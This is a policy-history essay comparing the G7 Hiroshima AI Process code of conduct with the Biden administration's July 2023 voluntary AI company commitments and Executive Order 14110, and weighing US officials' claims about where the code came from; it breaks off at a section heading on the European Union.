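# How the Biden administration presented the G7 Hiroshima AI Process as part of US voluntary AI policy

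## The company commitments, the G7 process and the documents of 30 October 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is the work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that the Group of Seven (G7) began in May 2023. Its main product is a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 leaders endorsed on 30 October 2023 together with eleven shorter Guiding Principles. On the same day, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed the US government on AI and placed some duties on companies. Three months earlier, seven AI companies had made eight voluntary promises to the White House, and US officials later presented the G7 code as an international version of those promises. How fair that description is depends largely on who wrote each text, whom it addresses, and what happens to someone who ignores it.

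### The G7 and the start of the process

The G7 countries are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of them first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, in what the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* describes as an informal forum for dialogue. Canada joined a year later. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it sets the priorities and hosts the summit. Japan held it in 2023.

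The G7 has stayed informal. It works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat, as the Government of Canada explains in *Canada and the G7*. Its agreements are therefore political promises between governments and are not legally binding. They can create duties for companies only if a government imposes those duties through its own law. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reports in *What Does the G7 Do?* that critics fault the group for a lack of follow-through. Still, consensus gives the texts some weight, since every member has accepted the wording.

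The AI process began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima. In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The ministers were to get help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which does policy research for its mostly rich member countries, and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which runs practical projects. The leaders suggested topics such as copyright, transparency and disinformation. They also conceded that "approaches and policy instruments" might "vary across G7 members".

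That concession mattered because the members were already taking different approaches to AI. The European Union was debating a binding law, as the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette noted in *G7 summit calls for international AI standards*. Biden briefed the other leaders on a meeting he had just held with the heads of AI companies and on a framework his government was preparing. The White House summary of the summit covers Ukraine, China, clean energy, development and nuclear disarmament, but does not mention the new AI process. Such summaries are selective, so the omission is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of the record, in which the process starts as a G7 project under Japanese leadership, with the United States as one participant.

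### The July 2023 commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House announced their promises in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text, with eight promises under three headings.

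Under safety, the companies promised to:

1. test their models by "red-teaming", which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, with both their own staff and outsiders;
2. work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Under security, they promised to:

3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs, against hackers and disloyal employees;
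4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.

Under trust, they promised to:

5. develop watermarks or similar means of showing that audio or images come from AI;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and what they are fit for;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

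The companies' promises about particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than the best available at the time. The text lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of the existing frontier. When the companies signed up, the promises to red-team models and report on them therefore applied only to future models, not to any that the public could already use.

The text contains no penalties either. The Associated Press, in a report PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that some promises involve outside oversight but don't specify who will audit the companies or hold them to account. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.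 In the same document, the administration said it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

By then the administration had already consulted 20 countries about the commitments. The White House list includes all six of the other G7 countries. It names France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but not the European Union itself. The administration also said it wanted the commitments to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima process. The list is decent evidence that the allies knew about the company commitments before they finished the G7 code, but much weaker evidence that they liked them, because the White House did not report how any of the governments responded.

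Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was coming. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The administration was still adding companies nine months after Biden signed the order, which suggests that it saw the commitments as more than a stopgap.

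### The leaders' statement and its two attachments

Meanwhile, in a G7 statement (2023) of 7 September, the digital ministers endorsed an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, one of several items they prepared for their leaders. The leaders published the results on 30 October.

The *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) has three paragraphs. In the first, the leaders welcome the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, and call on organisations that develop advanced AI to commit to applying the code. They also promise to review and update both documents as necessary, consulting beyond government, because the technology changes quickly. In the second, they direct ministers to finish a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" with the OECD and GPAI by the end of 2023, to consult widely inside and outside the G7, and to write a work plan for the next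 steps. In the third, they express their hopes for safe and widely shared AI and look forward to the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host.

The leaders "instruct" their ministers, who work for them, but only "call on" developers. The ministers delivered the framework and endorsed it on 1 December 2023, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Companies had no comparable deadline.

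Of the attachments, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* appears to have been drafted first, since it still contains a promise to write a code of conduct later. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* takes the same eleven points and adds detail to most of them, from testing before release to the protection of personal data. The G7 describes the code as "voluntary guidance" for use while governments develop more lasting rules, and accepts that different jurisdictions may implement the actions in their own ways. A member that endorsed the code could therefore pass a strict AI law or no AI law at all. The G7 also undertook to develop proposals for monitoring tools, so on 30 October there was not yet an agreed way to check whether anybody followed the code.

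The leaders' statement was a joint G7 document, though readers can easily mistake it for a US one. TechRepublic, in *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*, attributed the plan for the policy framework to "a White House statement". The White House did publish the text, but so did other governments. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released it as *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023), with both attachments, and the Canadian government put the same G7 text (2023) on its own site. That day, the European Commission published the code as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). In the official record of Biden's presidency, the editors filed the statement under "Joint Statements" and noted that they had no original to check it against.

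The "we" in the statement refers to all the G7 leaders, so its wording is good evidence of what the United States was willing to sign with its allies, but not of what the administration would have written alone. The American view has to be found in what US officials said in their own name. The White House seems to have issued no separate statement on the G7 that day. Biden mentioned the new code when he signed the executive order, but only in one sentence of a long speech (*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023).

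### Executive Order 14110

The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Most of it sets tasks and deadlines for federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for instance, had 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI systems. The Department of Energy had to plan tools for checking whether models could help someone create nuclear, chemical or biological threats. A year later the White House, in *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), counted more than one hundred actions that agencies had completed.

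For AI developers the main binding part is section 4.2. There Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that gives presidents powers over industry for the sake of national defence, and told the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days. It was to fall on companies that develop, or intend to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Roughly, these are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. A company had to tell the government about:

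- its training of such models, current or planned, and how it protects that training from attack;
- who owns and holds the model weights, and how it guards them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what it has done to meet safety objectives.

Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report that too.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, among other conditions. At full capacity, a cluster exactly at that threshold would need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a model. In practice it would take longer, because no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for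 days. Only a handful of very rich developers would have reached these thresholds, so most of the industry would never have had to file a report.

Biden made the duty sound stronger than it was. In his White House remarks he said that the order would make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and spoke of "rigorous independent test results". Section 4.2 required a company to hand over the results of its red-team tests, but it did not require an independent body to run them, or an official to approve a model before its release. Reporting was still a legal duty under the order, which it was not under the July commitments or the G7 code. The order was also easier to undo than an act of Congress, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Glover records in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on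 AI*.

### "Voluntary" and "risk-based"

The terms "voluntary" and "risk-based" mean different things, though both come up often in discussions of the G7 code. People sometimes confuse them and treat a risk-based approach as a gentler alternative to regulation.

An instrument is voluntary if nobody has a legal duty to join it and nobody faces a legal penalty under it for failing to meet its terms. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers or break a separate law against misleading them, but a regulator cannot enforce the promise itself.

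A risk-based rule requires more precautions from developers whose systems could do more harm. The G7 code is risk-based in this sense, since organisations should follow its eleven actions "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". The code is also voluntary, but a risk-based rule need not be.

The reporting requirement in the White House order shows that a rule can be both risk-based and binding. Developers had to report most models above a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, presumably because even a fairly small model of that kind might help someone make a weapon.

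US policy on 30 October 2023 therefore had a voluntary part and a mandatory part that overlapped on some subjects, such as the protection of model weights. In July the companies had promised this protection, and the G7 code recommended it. The order required a developer above the threshold to tell the government what protection it had in place, though section 4.2 set no minimum standard. The same developer could reject the G7 code without breaking any law.

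## How US officials described the G7 code

Between July 2023 and May 2024, US officials said that the G7 code came out of the July commitments, that it gave the leading democracies a common approach to AI, and that voluntary principles were the right place to start, with law to follow. Any one of these three claims could be true without the others. The G7 governments might, for instance, have adopted a largely American text and continued to disagree about whether to regulate.

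### The plan to spread the commitments

The administration had promised an international code in the July document. Three days later, on 24 July 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo named the G7 as the place to work on it. In *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*, they wrote that the United States would use the "Japan-led Hiroshima Process to expand and internationalise these commitments". Their departments would do much of the work.

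US officials hoped the G7 work would produce more than a list of actions for companies. They wrote that it could inform a code for both "private actors and governments" and "common regulatory principles for states". The code that the leaders endorsed in October applies only to developers, so the administration still had to pursue the common regulatory principles.

Blinken and Raimondo's article is better evidence of American intentions than anything officials said after October, because they stated their aim three months before the agreement was reached. Officials who praised the finished agreement may have been claiming credit in hindsight. But the G7 leaders had started the process in May, two months before the companies made their promises. The United States therefore planned to add American content to an existing project led by Japan.

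On 30 October, when the leaders endorsed the code, the administration said little about this plan. *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House fact sheet on the new order, mentions the G7 only once. The White House said that the order's actions "support and complement Japan's leadership" of the Hiroshima process, the phrase it had used about the company commitments in July. It said the actions also supported and complemented Britain's AI summit, India's chairmanship of GPAI and discussions at the United Nations. The White House had added the European Union to its July list of governments consulted, but it did not mention the code or suggest that the G7 had borrowed from the United States.

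Vice President Kamala Harris was less deferential at the signing ceremony, where she said that America can "build global consensus in a way that no other country can" (*Remarks by President Biden and Vice President Harris on the Administration's Commitment*, 2023). She was talking about AI policy in general, so the remark is evidence of how the administration saw its role in the world but has little bearing on who wrote the code.

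### The instruction to the State Department

Section 11 of Biden's order, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", made it official policy to spread the company commitments to other countries. Section 11(a)(ii) instructed the Secretary of State to lead work on an international framework for AI. Like the July article, it covered both voluntary commitments and regulation. The secretary was to encourage friendly governments to back voluntary commitments "similar to those that United States companies have made" and to develop "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations".

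The order does not mention the G7 or the Hiroshima process, in section 11 or elsewhere. Section 2(h), which sets out the general policy on international work, calls for "common approaches to shared challenges" with allies and partners, and for promoting AI safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". The omission probably means little, because Biden was instructing his own departments and left the choice of forum to the diplomats. He gave them no deadline for this task, although he gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce a plan for promoting technical standards abroad.

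The instruction in Biden's order is good evidence that the US had a policy of encouraging allies to adopt commitments like its own. But Biden still treated this as work to be done on the day the G7 published its code, so the order is not evidence that the code resulted from that policy.

Two days later, on 1 November, Harris (2023) set out the principles behind American AI policy in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at the US embassy in London the day before she joined the British summit. She did not mention the code, though she could easily have presented it as an American success. The G7 came up once, in a list of bodies with which the United States would continue to work, but she did announce that 30 countries had joined a US-sponsored declaration on military AI. She presented the United States as leading mainly by example, saying that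 the administration wanted its domestic policies, including new rules for the government's own use of AI, to "serve as a model for global policy".

### The claim about origin

The explicit claim that the code came from the company commitments dates from Nathaniel Fick's Senate testimony on 15 November 2023. Fick, the ambassador in charge of the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, said that the G7 had just released a code which "draws heavily from the voluntary commitments". His prepared text credits "strong U.S. engagement" in the G7, which he changed to "strong U.S. leadership and engagement" when he spoke. The testimony is published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024).

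He went further in written answers to the committee's chairman, Senator Ben Cardin, saying that the code's eleven principles "are directly inspired by and reinforce the U.S. Voluntary Commitments" and that the G7's work had "helped to internationalize our own domestic efforts". Blinken and Raimondo had also used the word "internationalize" in July, and the State Department was now telling Congress that it had made progress on that publicly stated goal.

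Fick's bureau led American diplomacy on the subject, so he was well placed to know. He also had reasons to present the department's role favorably. The committee oversees the State Department, and in the same set of answers he told it that more staff and money "remain a necessity" and argued for a new foreign assistance fund for digital policy. That does not make his account false, but he did not say which actions the United States had proposed, what the other governments had changed, or what Japan had initially proposed.

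His testimony is strong evidence of how the administration wanted Congress to see the code. It can't show how much the United States influenced the code, and "inspired by" could describe almost any resemblance. Drafts of the code, the recollections of Japanese and European negotiators, or a close comparison of the two texts would be better evidence of that influence.

In Fick's account, the code drew on the US commitments but had not replaced them, which complicates the idea that it was simply the commitments in international form. His prepared statement listed two recruitment efforts by the department, one to get more companies around the world to join the commitments and another "to broaden adherence to the Code of Conduct". When Senator James Risch, the committee's senior Republican, asked him about voluntary compliance, Fick replied that he wanted companies everywhere to support the commitments,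 and then wanted these "to become the basis of codes and frameworks for governments".

### The claim about alignment

Fick also told Cardin in writing that the code was "a common approach among the world's leading democracies". He pointed out that the G7 had released it before the British summit and before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had asked what the AI Act would do to American companies. Fick replied that the law was partly out of date because the Europeans had first drafted it before the release of ChatGPT. He said that, as it stood, it would hinder cooperation between American and European police, for example in the use of facial recognition at borders. Companies on both sides of the Atlantic had told him that it did too little to protect intellectual property. He also thought that it would deter people from starting AI businesses in Europe,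 and that continental Europe had already "regulated itself out" of cloud computing.

He had also been making this case abroad. In the three weeks before the hearing he had met the German minister responsible for digital policy, and the week before it he had put the argument to President Emmanuel Macron in France. He told Ricketts that Britain was "leaning very strongly toward our model".

About two weeks after the G7 leaders endorsed a common code, Fick, the American ambassador for digital policy, was lobbying two G7 governments over a law that they and the rest of the European Union were negotiating. This is consistent with the claim of a common approach only if the claim means that the G7 governments agreed on what a responsible developer should do. Fick's testimony shows that they had not agreed on whether the law should require it.

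He more or less conceded the point later in the hearing. Senator Todd Young of Indiana asked how the department meant to harmonise AI policy across countries. Fick replied that "four strands" had recently come together:

- the G7 code
- Biden's executive order
- the communiqué from the British summit at Bletchley Park
- the EU AI Act, then in "trilogue", the negotiations between the European Parliament, the member governments and the European Commission

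The next step, he said, was "to try to drive these to convergence" in a comprehensive policy framework, which implies that the G7 code had not already settled the matter. Young asked whether the department had chosen a format or decided which countries would take part. Fick said the two options were a new club of "techno democracies" or existing alliances, and that the department preferred to use existing organisations.

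Much of the hearing was about China and Russia, which helps explain why even this modest alignment was worth claiming. Cardin and Risch both doubted that either country would follow voluntary rules, and Fick agreed that they would not. He argued that a broad coalition behind a set of norms would leave rivals visibly outside it and give the United States "the legitimacy and the moral authority to call them out". This requires the democracies to endorse the same norms, but not to have identical laws. Fick did want closer cooperation than this. He criticised the idea of "digital sovereignty", which he said even America's closest European allies advocated, and proposed "digital solidarity" instead.

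The State Department took up the theme of a coalition in May 2024 in its *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, which contrasts a "rights-respecting" digital policy with the conduct of autocratic states. The department accused those states of using digital tools to threaten peace and undermine human rights. In a passage that the cybersecurity outlet SecureWorld quotes, the department said that the United States and its partners would build on the "early successes" of the G7 code, Biden's order and the British summit. The passage includes three of Fick's four strands but omits the AI Act, about which he had complained to the Senate. It also presents the G7 code and the American order as separate achievements, without suggesting that one came from the other.

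### The claim about sequence

Cardin asked Fick at the hearing whether the United States was relying on example alone or looking for "more enforceable ways" to set international limits. Fick gave two reasons for starting with voluntary commitments: "Voluntary equals innovation. Voluntary also equals speed." On innovation, he argued that promises companies choose to make do not constrain them, and that the United States was in a race with its rivals and could not risk holding its own companies back. He added that the commitments helped governments build an international consensus. He called them "a first step" and did not intend them to be the last in either domestic or international governance.

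The argument from speed supports this sequence quite well. Companies can make promises within weeks, while a legislature may need years, and the promises are better than nothing in the meantime. Fick used the AI Act as an example of a technology changing faster than a bill. But the argument from innovation, taken seriously, is a reason to keep the rules voluntary. If binding rules would slow American companies down in a race with China, they would presumably still do so in two or three years, unless the race had ended by then.

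Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming asked Fick whether light or heavy regulation would be better for American leadership. Fick did not clearly favor either. He said that there was "a role for appropriate regulation of such powerful tech", and that the health of the innovation economy had to be the "North Star".

Harris had described the same sequence in London, but she treated the voluntary stage as a gap for Congress to close quickly, while Fick saw real advantages in it. She called the commitments a "minimum" baseline, using the word twice, and said more had to follow because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, public safety and even the stability of democracies. She called for legislation and added that existing laws already applied to AI companies and were enforceable. Her position was closer than Fick's to the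 July document, in which the White House had said that managing the risks of AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement".

Neither of them promised that the G7 code itself would become binding. Cardin asked in writing whether the administration expected the Hiroshima process to lead to more enforceable actions. Fick did not answer yes or no. He repeated the case for beginning with voluntary principles and added that they kept governments in step with companies and researchers. He then wrote that domestic regulations, "which may include enforceable actions based on a risk-based framework", could inform international discussions, and that Biden supported bipartisan legislation along those lines. On this view, binding rules would come from national legislatures, which for the US meant Congress. That left the international side of the policy dependent on domestic politics,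 as Fick seemed to recognise when he told the senators that American foreign policy in any area is rarely stronger than domestic policy in the same area.

The phrase "voluntary, risk-based approach" fits the G7 code but describes only part of the administration's AI policy. Biden, Harris and Fick all said they wanted legislation, and Biden had already imposed a reporting duty. The phrase also obscures what officials meant by "risk-based". Fick included a risk-based framework among America's general priorities for international AI governance, but when he was specific about it, he was writing about future regulation, some of it possibly enforceable. Ricketts used the same term for the EU AI Act, and Fick did not dispute it, although he had many objections to that law.

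## How closely the G7 code follows the company commitments

Fick told the Senate that the July commitments had directly inspired all eleven of the code's actions. The table below tests this by comparing the White House's July text with the G7 code. A match is close where both texts cover the same subject in much the same terms, partial where the companies had promised only some of what the G7 asks for, and absent where the July text has at most a passing mention. These ratings are judgements, and a stricter reader might lower one or two.

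| Action in the G7 code | Nearest July commitment | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the AI lifecycle | 1. Red-teaming | Close | G7 adds more risks and repeated testing |
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release | 4. Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | Partial | G7 adds monitoring, but only suggests rewards |
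| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limits and proper uses | 6. Public reports | Close | G7 adds risks to human rights |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Information sharing | Close | G7 adds incident reports |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None | Absent | Companies had promised only to disclose their safety procedures |
| 6. Invest in security | 3. Protection of model weights | Close | G7 adds servers, algorithms and datasets |
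| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Watermarking or similar means | Close | G7 does not limit this to audio and images |
| 8. Give priority to research on risks | 7. Research on societal risks | Close | G7 adds disinformation and environmental effects |
| 9. Build AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | Close | G7 puts more weight on education and global health |
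| 10. Develop and adopt international technical standards | Parts of 2 and 5 | Partial | G7 makes standards a separate action |
| 11. Manage input data; protect personal data and intellectual property | None | Absent | Companies had promised only to advance privacy in general |

All eight promises turn up in the code, each under its own action, which leaves three actions over.

### Shared wording

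The two texts share details as well as subjects. The companies promised to pay attention to five kinds of risk when testing their models: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; systems that use tools or control physical equipment; models that copy themselves; and societal harms such as bias. The G7 code lists the same five in the same order, then adds threats to democratic values and human rights, and the risk of a chain reaction that could affect a whole city or community.

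The G7 code follows the July text even in an aside about hacking skills. The July text acknowledges that developers might want to keep such skills in a model, "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications", and the G7 code uses the same words. Both texts propose "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who report weaknesses. Both say developers should protect model weights as carefully as their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

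The G7 code also seems to retain some wording from the company commitments. It calls its eleven items actions, but one sentence under action 1 begins "Organizations making these commitments". The White House introduced the explanation of each of its eight promises with "Companies making this commitment".

These sentences are too similar to have been written independently, although two groups writing separately about AI risk would probably both have mentioned weapons and cyberattacks. The White House published its text on 21 July and the G7 ministers published their first list of principles on 7 September, so the G7 drafters almost certainly borrowed from the White House text, unless both groups used an earlier unpublished document. Fick's statement that the code "draws heavily" on the commitments is well supported.

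His stronger claim, about all eleven actions, is less well supported. Under action 5, the G7 asks organisations to adopt risk management policies, disclose them, keep them up to date and train staff in them. A company could have kept all its July promises without having such a policy.

The G7 code's action on technical standards builds on promises the companies had already made. They had agreed to set up or join a forum for shared standards, with NIST's risk management framework as an example, and to work with standards bodies on labelling. The G7 combined these promises into a separate action, extended it to subjects such as cybersecurity and public reporting, and dropped the reference to the American framework.

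The biggest addition is action 11, in which the G7 encourages developers to respect other people's intellectual property, including copyrighted material. The July text doesn't cover training data, and it mentions intellectual property only when it treats the companies' own unreleased model weights as a core business asset. A promise to respect copyright would have been much more awkward for companies that train models on billions of texts and images.

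### Labelling AI-generated content

Action 7 shows how the G7 could copy a company promise and still change it. In July the companies promised to develop watermarks or provenance systems (records of where a piece of content came from) for audio and visual content. Like the other promises about particular models, this one applied only to systems beyond the existing frontier. It also covered only publicly available systems that a company introduced after developing its watermark. It excluded text, sounds and images that nobody would mistake for reality, and those designed to be recognisably artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. Within these limits the promise was fairly firm. The companies would build both the marking system and tools for checking whether their own systems had produced a particular item.

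The G7 asks any organisation that develops advanced AI to do much the same for "content", without limiting this to sound and images, so action 7 presumably covers text too. It has no exemption for assistants' voices and no start date. The G7 also encourages labels or disclaimers that tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which the companies had not promised. But it asks for marking only "where technically feasible", and organisations need only "endeavor" to develop the checking tools. The two texts are almost identical on the record attached to an item, which should name the service or model that produced the item but can leave out the user.

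Suppose one of the seven companies had released a new essay-writing chatbot in November 2023, a little weaker than GPT-4. The July promise on labelling would not have applied, both because the chatbot wrote text and because it was not powerful enough. Under the code, assuming the chatbot counted as advanced, the company should have told users they were talking to a machine and marked the essays if feasible, though it would have decided for itself whether marking text was feasible.

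### Which models, organisations and stages

The rest of the code also has wider coverage and softer wording than the company commitments. It covers "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models and generative AI. It sets no threshold for how powerful a model must be or how much computing it uses, and it does not exempt models already on the market. The July promises on testing and reporting did not cover GPT-4, which would surely have counted as advanced in October 2023. But "most advanced" is vaguer than the July threshold, and a developer could argue that last year's model no longer qualifies.

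The July text records what particular companies had agreed to do. The G7 addresses its code to organisations in general and says that companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it, so many more organisations could sign up.

The companies' commitments focused on the release of a new model. They would test it, publish a report on it, guard its weights until release and reward people who found faults in it. The G7 asks organisations to apply the code's actions, where relevant, to design, development, deployment and use. That means testing at several points and monitoring for incidents and misuse after deployment.

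The code is weaker than the July text on some of the points they share. The companies committed to setting up bounties or adding AI systems to their existing bounty programmes, whereas organisations under the code "are encouraged to consider" such measures. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" are also far more common in the code. The wording may be weaker because the code was written for universities and small laboratories as well as for Google, or because seven governments and the European Union had to agree on it.

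Some of the G7's opening passages have no counterpart in the companies' July commitments. The G7 says organisations should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to human rights. It also reminds states of their duties under human rights law. The companies had promised to study and reduce many of these dangers, but had not agreed to rule out any kind of system.

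### The OECD principles and the US-EU code

The G7 describes the code as building on a different source, the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD adopted in May 2019 with American support. These principles are brief and general, and they predate ChatGPT by more than three years, so the drafters cannot have taken the passages on self-replicating models or bug bounties from them. But the principles already called for safety throughout a system's lifecycle, for records of datasets, processes and decisions, and for systematic risk management. The G7 asks for all three, so the principles help explain the parts of actions 1 and 5 that are missing from the July text.

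The plan for a voluntary international code also predates the company commitments. On 31 May 2023, the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for senior American and European officials, met in Luleå, Sweden. At the meeting, Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, announced that a draft code of conduct would follow within weeks. She said it might include watermarking and external audits, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The law firm Covington reported in *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) that the finished text would go to the G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal.

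The Europeans seem to have been keener on the code than the Americans. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Mark Scott, a Politico journalist who had been in Luleå and talked to Vestager. Scott said the Commission had written a two-page note on the code by itself, and Vestager had handed it to Raimondo over lunch. He did not know whether the Commerce Department and the White House would agree to it, and expected the US and EU to struggle to get "beyond platitudes".

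Blinken publicly supported the idea, saying that the council could help establish voluntary codes open to all like-minded countries, according to Science|Business' *EU and US hatch transatlantic plan to rein in ChatGPT* (2023). However, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) does not mention a code. In the statement, the two sides reaffirmed "a risk-based approach to AI" and agreed to do more work on generative AI that would complement the Hiroshima process.

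Seven weeks before the companies made their commitments, the Commission was already promoting a voluntary code, intended for the G7, that might include watermarking. This counts against the view that Washington had the idea and its allies then adopted it. It counts much less against the claim about wording, because a two-page note could not have included most of the detail that the G7 code and the July text share.

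The White House had consulted the other G7 governments beforehand, so the July text may itself contain suggestions from allies, which makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. Watermarking is the obvious candidate, though American officials and companies could easily have thought of it themselves.

### The drafting in September and October

In the G7 (2023) statement of 7 September, the digital ministers listed ten principles that the code might contain. Eight cover the subjects of the July commitments, and the item on public reporting repeats the July heading almost word for word. The other two, risk management and technical standards, were therefore added within seven weeks of the White House announcement, before the governments had settled the rest of the text.

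Action 11 came later. Over the summer, the OECD had prepared a report, with input from the G7 working group, that identified intellectual property and privacy among the main concerns across the G7. In September, the ministers said they would keep considering both. A draft of the Guiding Principles that became public on 13 October included an eleventh item. According to Covington's (2023) summary, developers would introduce "data input controls and audit" and commit to safeguards on the use of personal data, protected intellectual property and any data that might give a model harmful capabilities.

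The leaders published a milder version seventeen days later. It replaced "controls and audit" with "measures", only encouraged safeguards, and dropped the reference to data that could produce harmful capabilities. Any of the governments could have asked for the changes, as could companies that answered the Commission's consultation. Fick's worries about burdening American companies give some reason to suspect the Americans.

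The US and the EU also differed over whether AI rules should be binding. By September, the ministers had addressed this in a statement that allowed each jurisdiction to apply the principles through "legal frameworks", voluntary commitments or both.

Reports from the last stage of the talks say little about what each participant wanted. Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that the final agreement came while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, was visiting the United States to coordinate AI policy. The timing is consistent with an important American role, but it could be a coincidence.

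### Competing accounts of authorship

The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) says that the EU and the other G7 members "jointly developed" the principles. It dates the Commission's own work on a code to the Luleå meeting and does not mention the American commitments. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the principles and the code reflected "EU values".

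The Commission also said that a stakeholder survey had informed the principles. It opened the survey on 13 October and closed it a week later, ten days before publication. The survey might have affected the last changes to action 11, but not the overall structure, which dates from September. Shrishak (2023), in *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, objected for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that the principles would not enable people harmed by AI systems to complain to a regulator or go to court. The final code did not give them either right.

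*国際動向報告（広島AIプロセス等）* (2025), the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' own account, says that Japan led the rule-making. Yoichi Iida, an official at that ministry, chaired the G7 working group. His *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024) also traces the OECD principles to a discussion that Japan proposed to the G7 in 2016. A chair normally has a good deal of control over a draft, but Iida's role does not show that Japanese officials wrote the code's text.

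Inflection AI, which had signed up to the commitments in July, supported the American account. Its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* says the code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July". The company published this on the same day as the code, about two weeks before Fick testified, so it was not repeating his claim. It also credited Japan with starting the review. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the code more broadly, as building on existing policies across the G7.

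These accounts could all be true. The Commission may have pushed for a code, and Japan may have run the drafting, while the drafters took most of their detail from the American text. The shared wording is strong evidence of American influence, but it does not show who brought that wording into the talks. American negotiators may have proposed it, as Fick implied when he spoke of US leadership, or Japanese officials may have chosen it because it was recent, public and already acceptable to the companies that mattered most. Settling the question would require attributed drafts or the recollections of people in the working group.

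## What allied governments and companies did after the code was agreed

All seven governments and the European Union endorsed the finished code, which Fick told the Senate was a common approach among the leading democracies. Their later conduct is a stricter test of that claim than their endorsement, because a government gives up little by endorsing a voluntary text and more by passing a law or declining to pass one. But elections, lobbying and new models also affected AI policy after October 2023, so later decisions can show whether the governments agreed with each other but seldom whether the code influenced them.

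### The European Union

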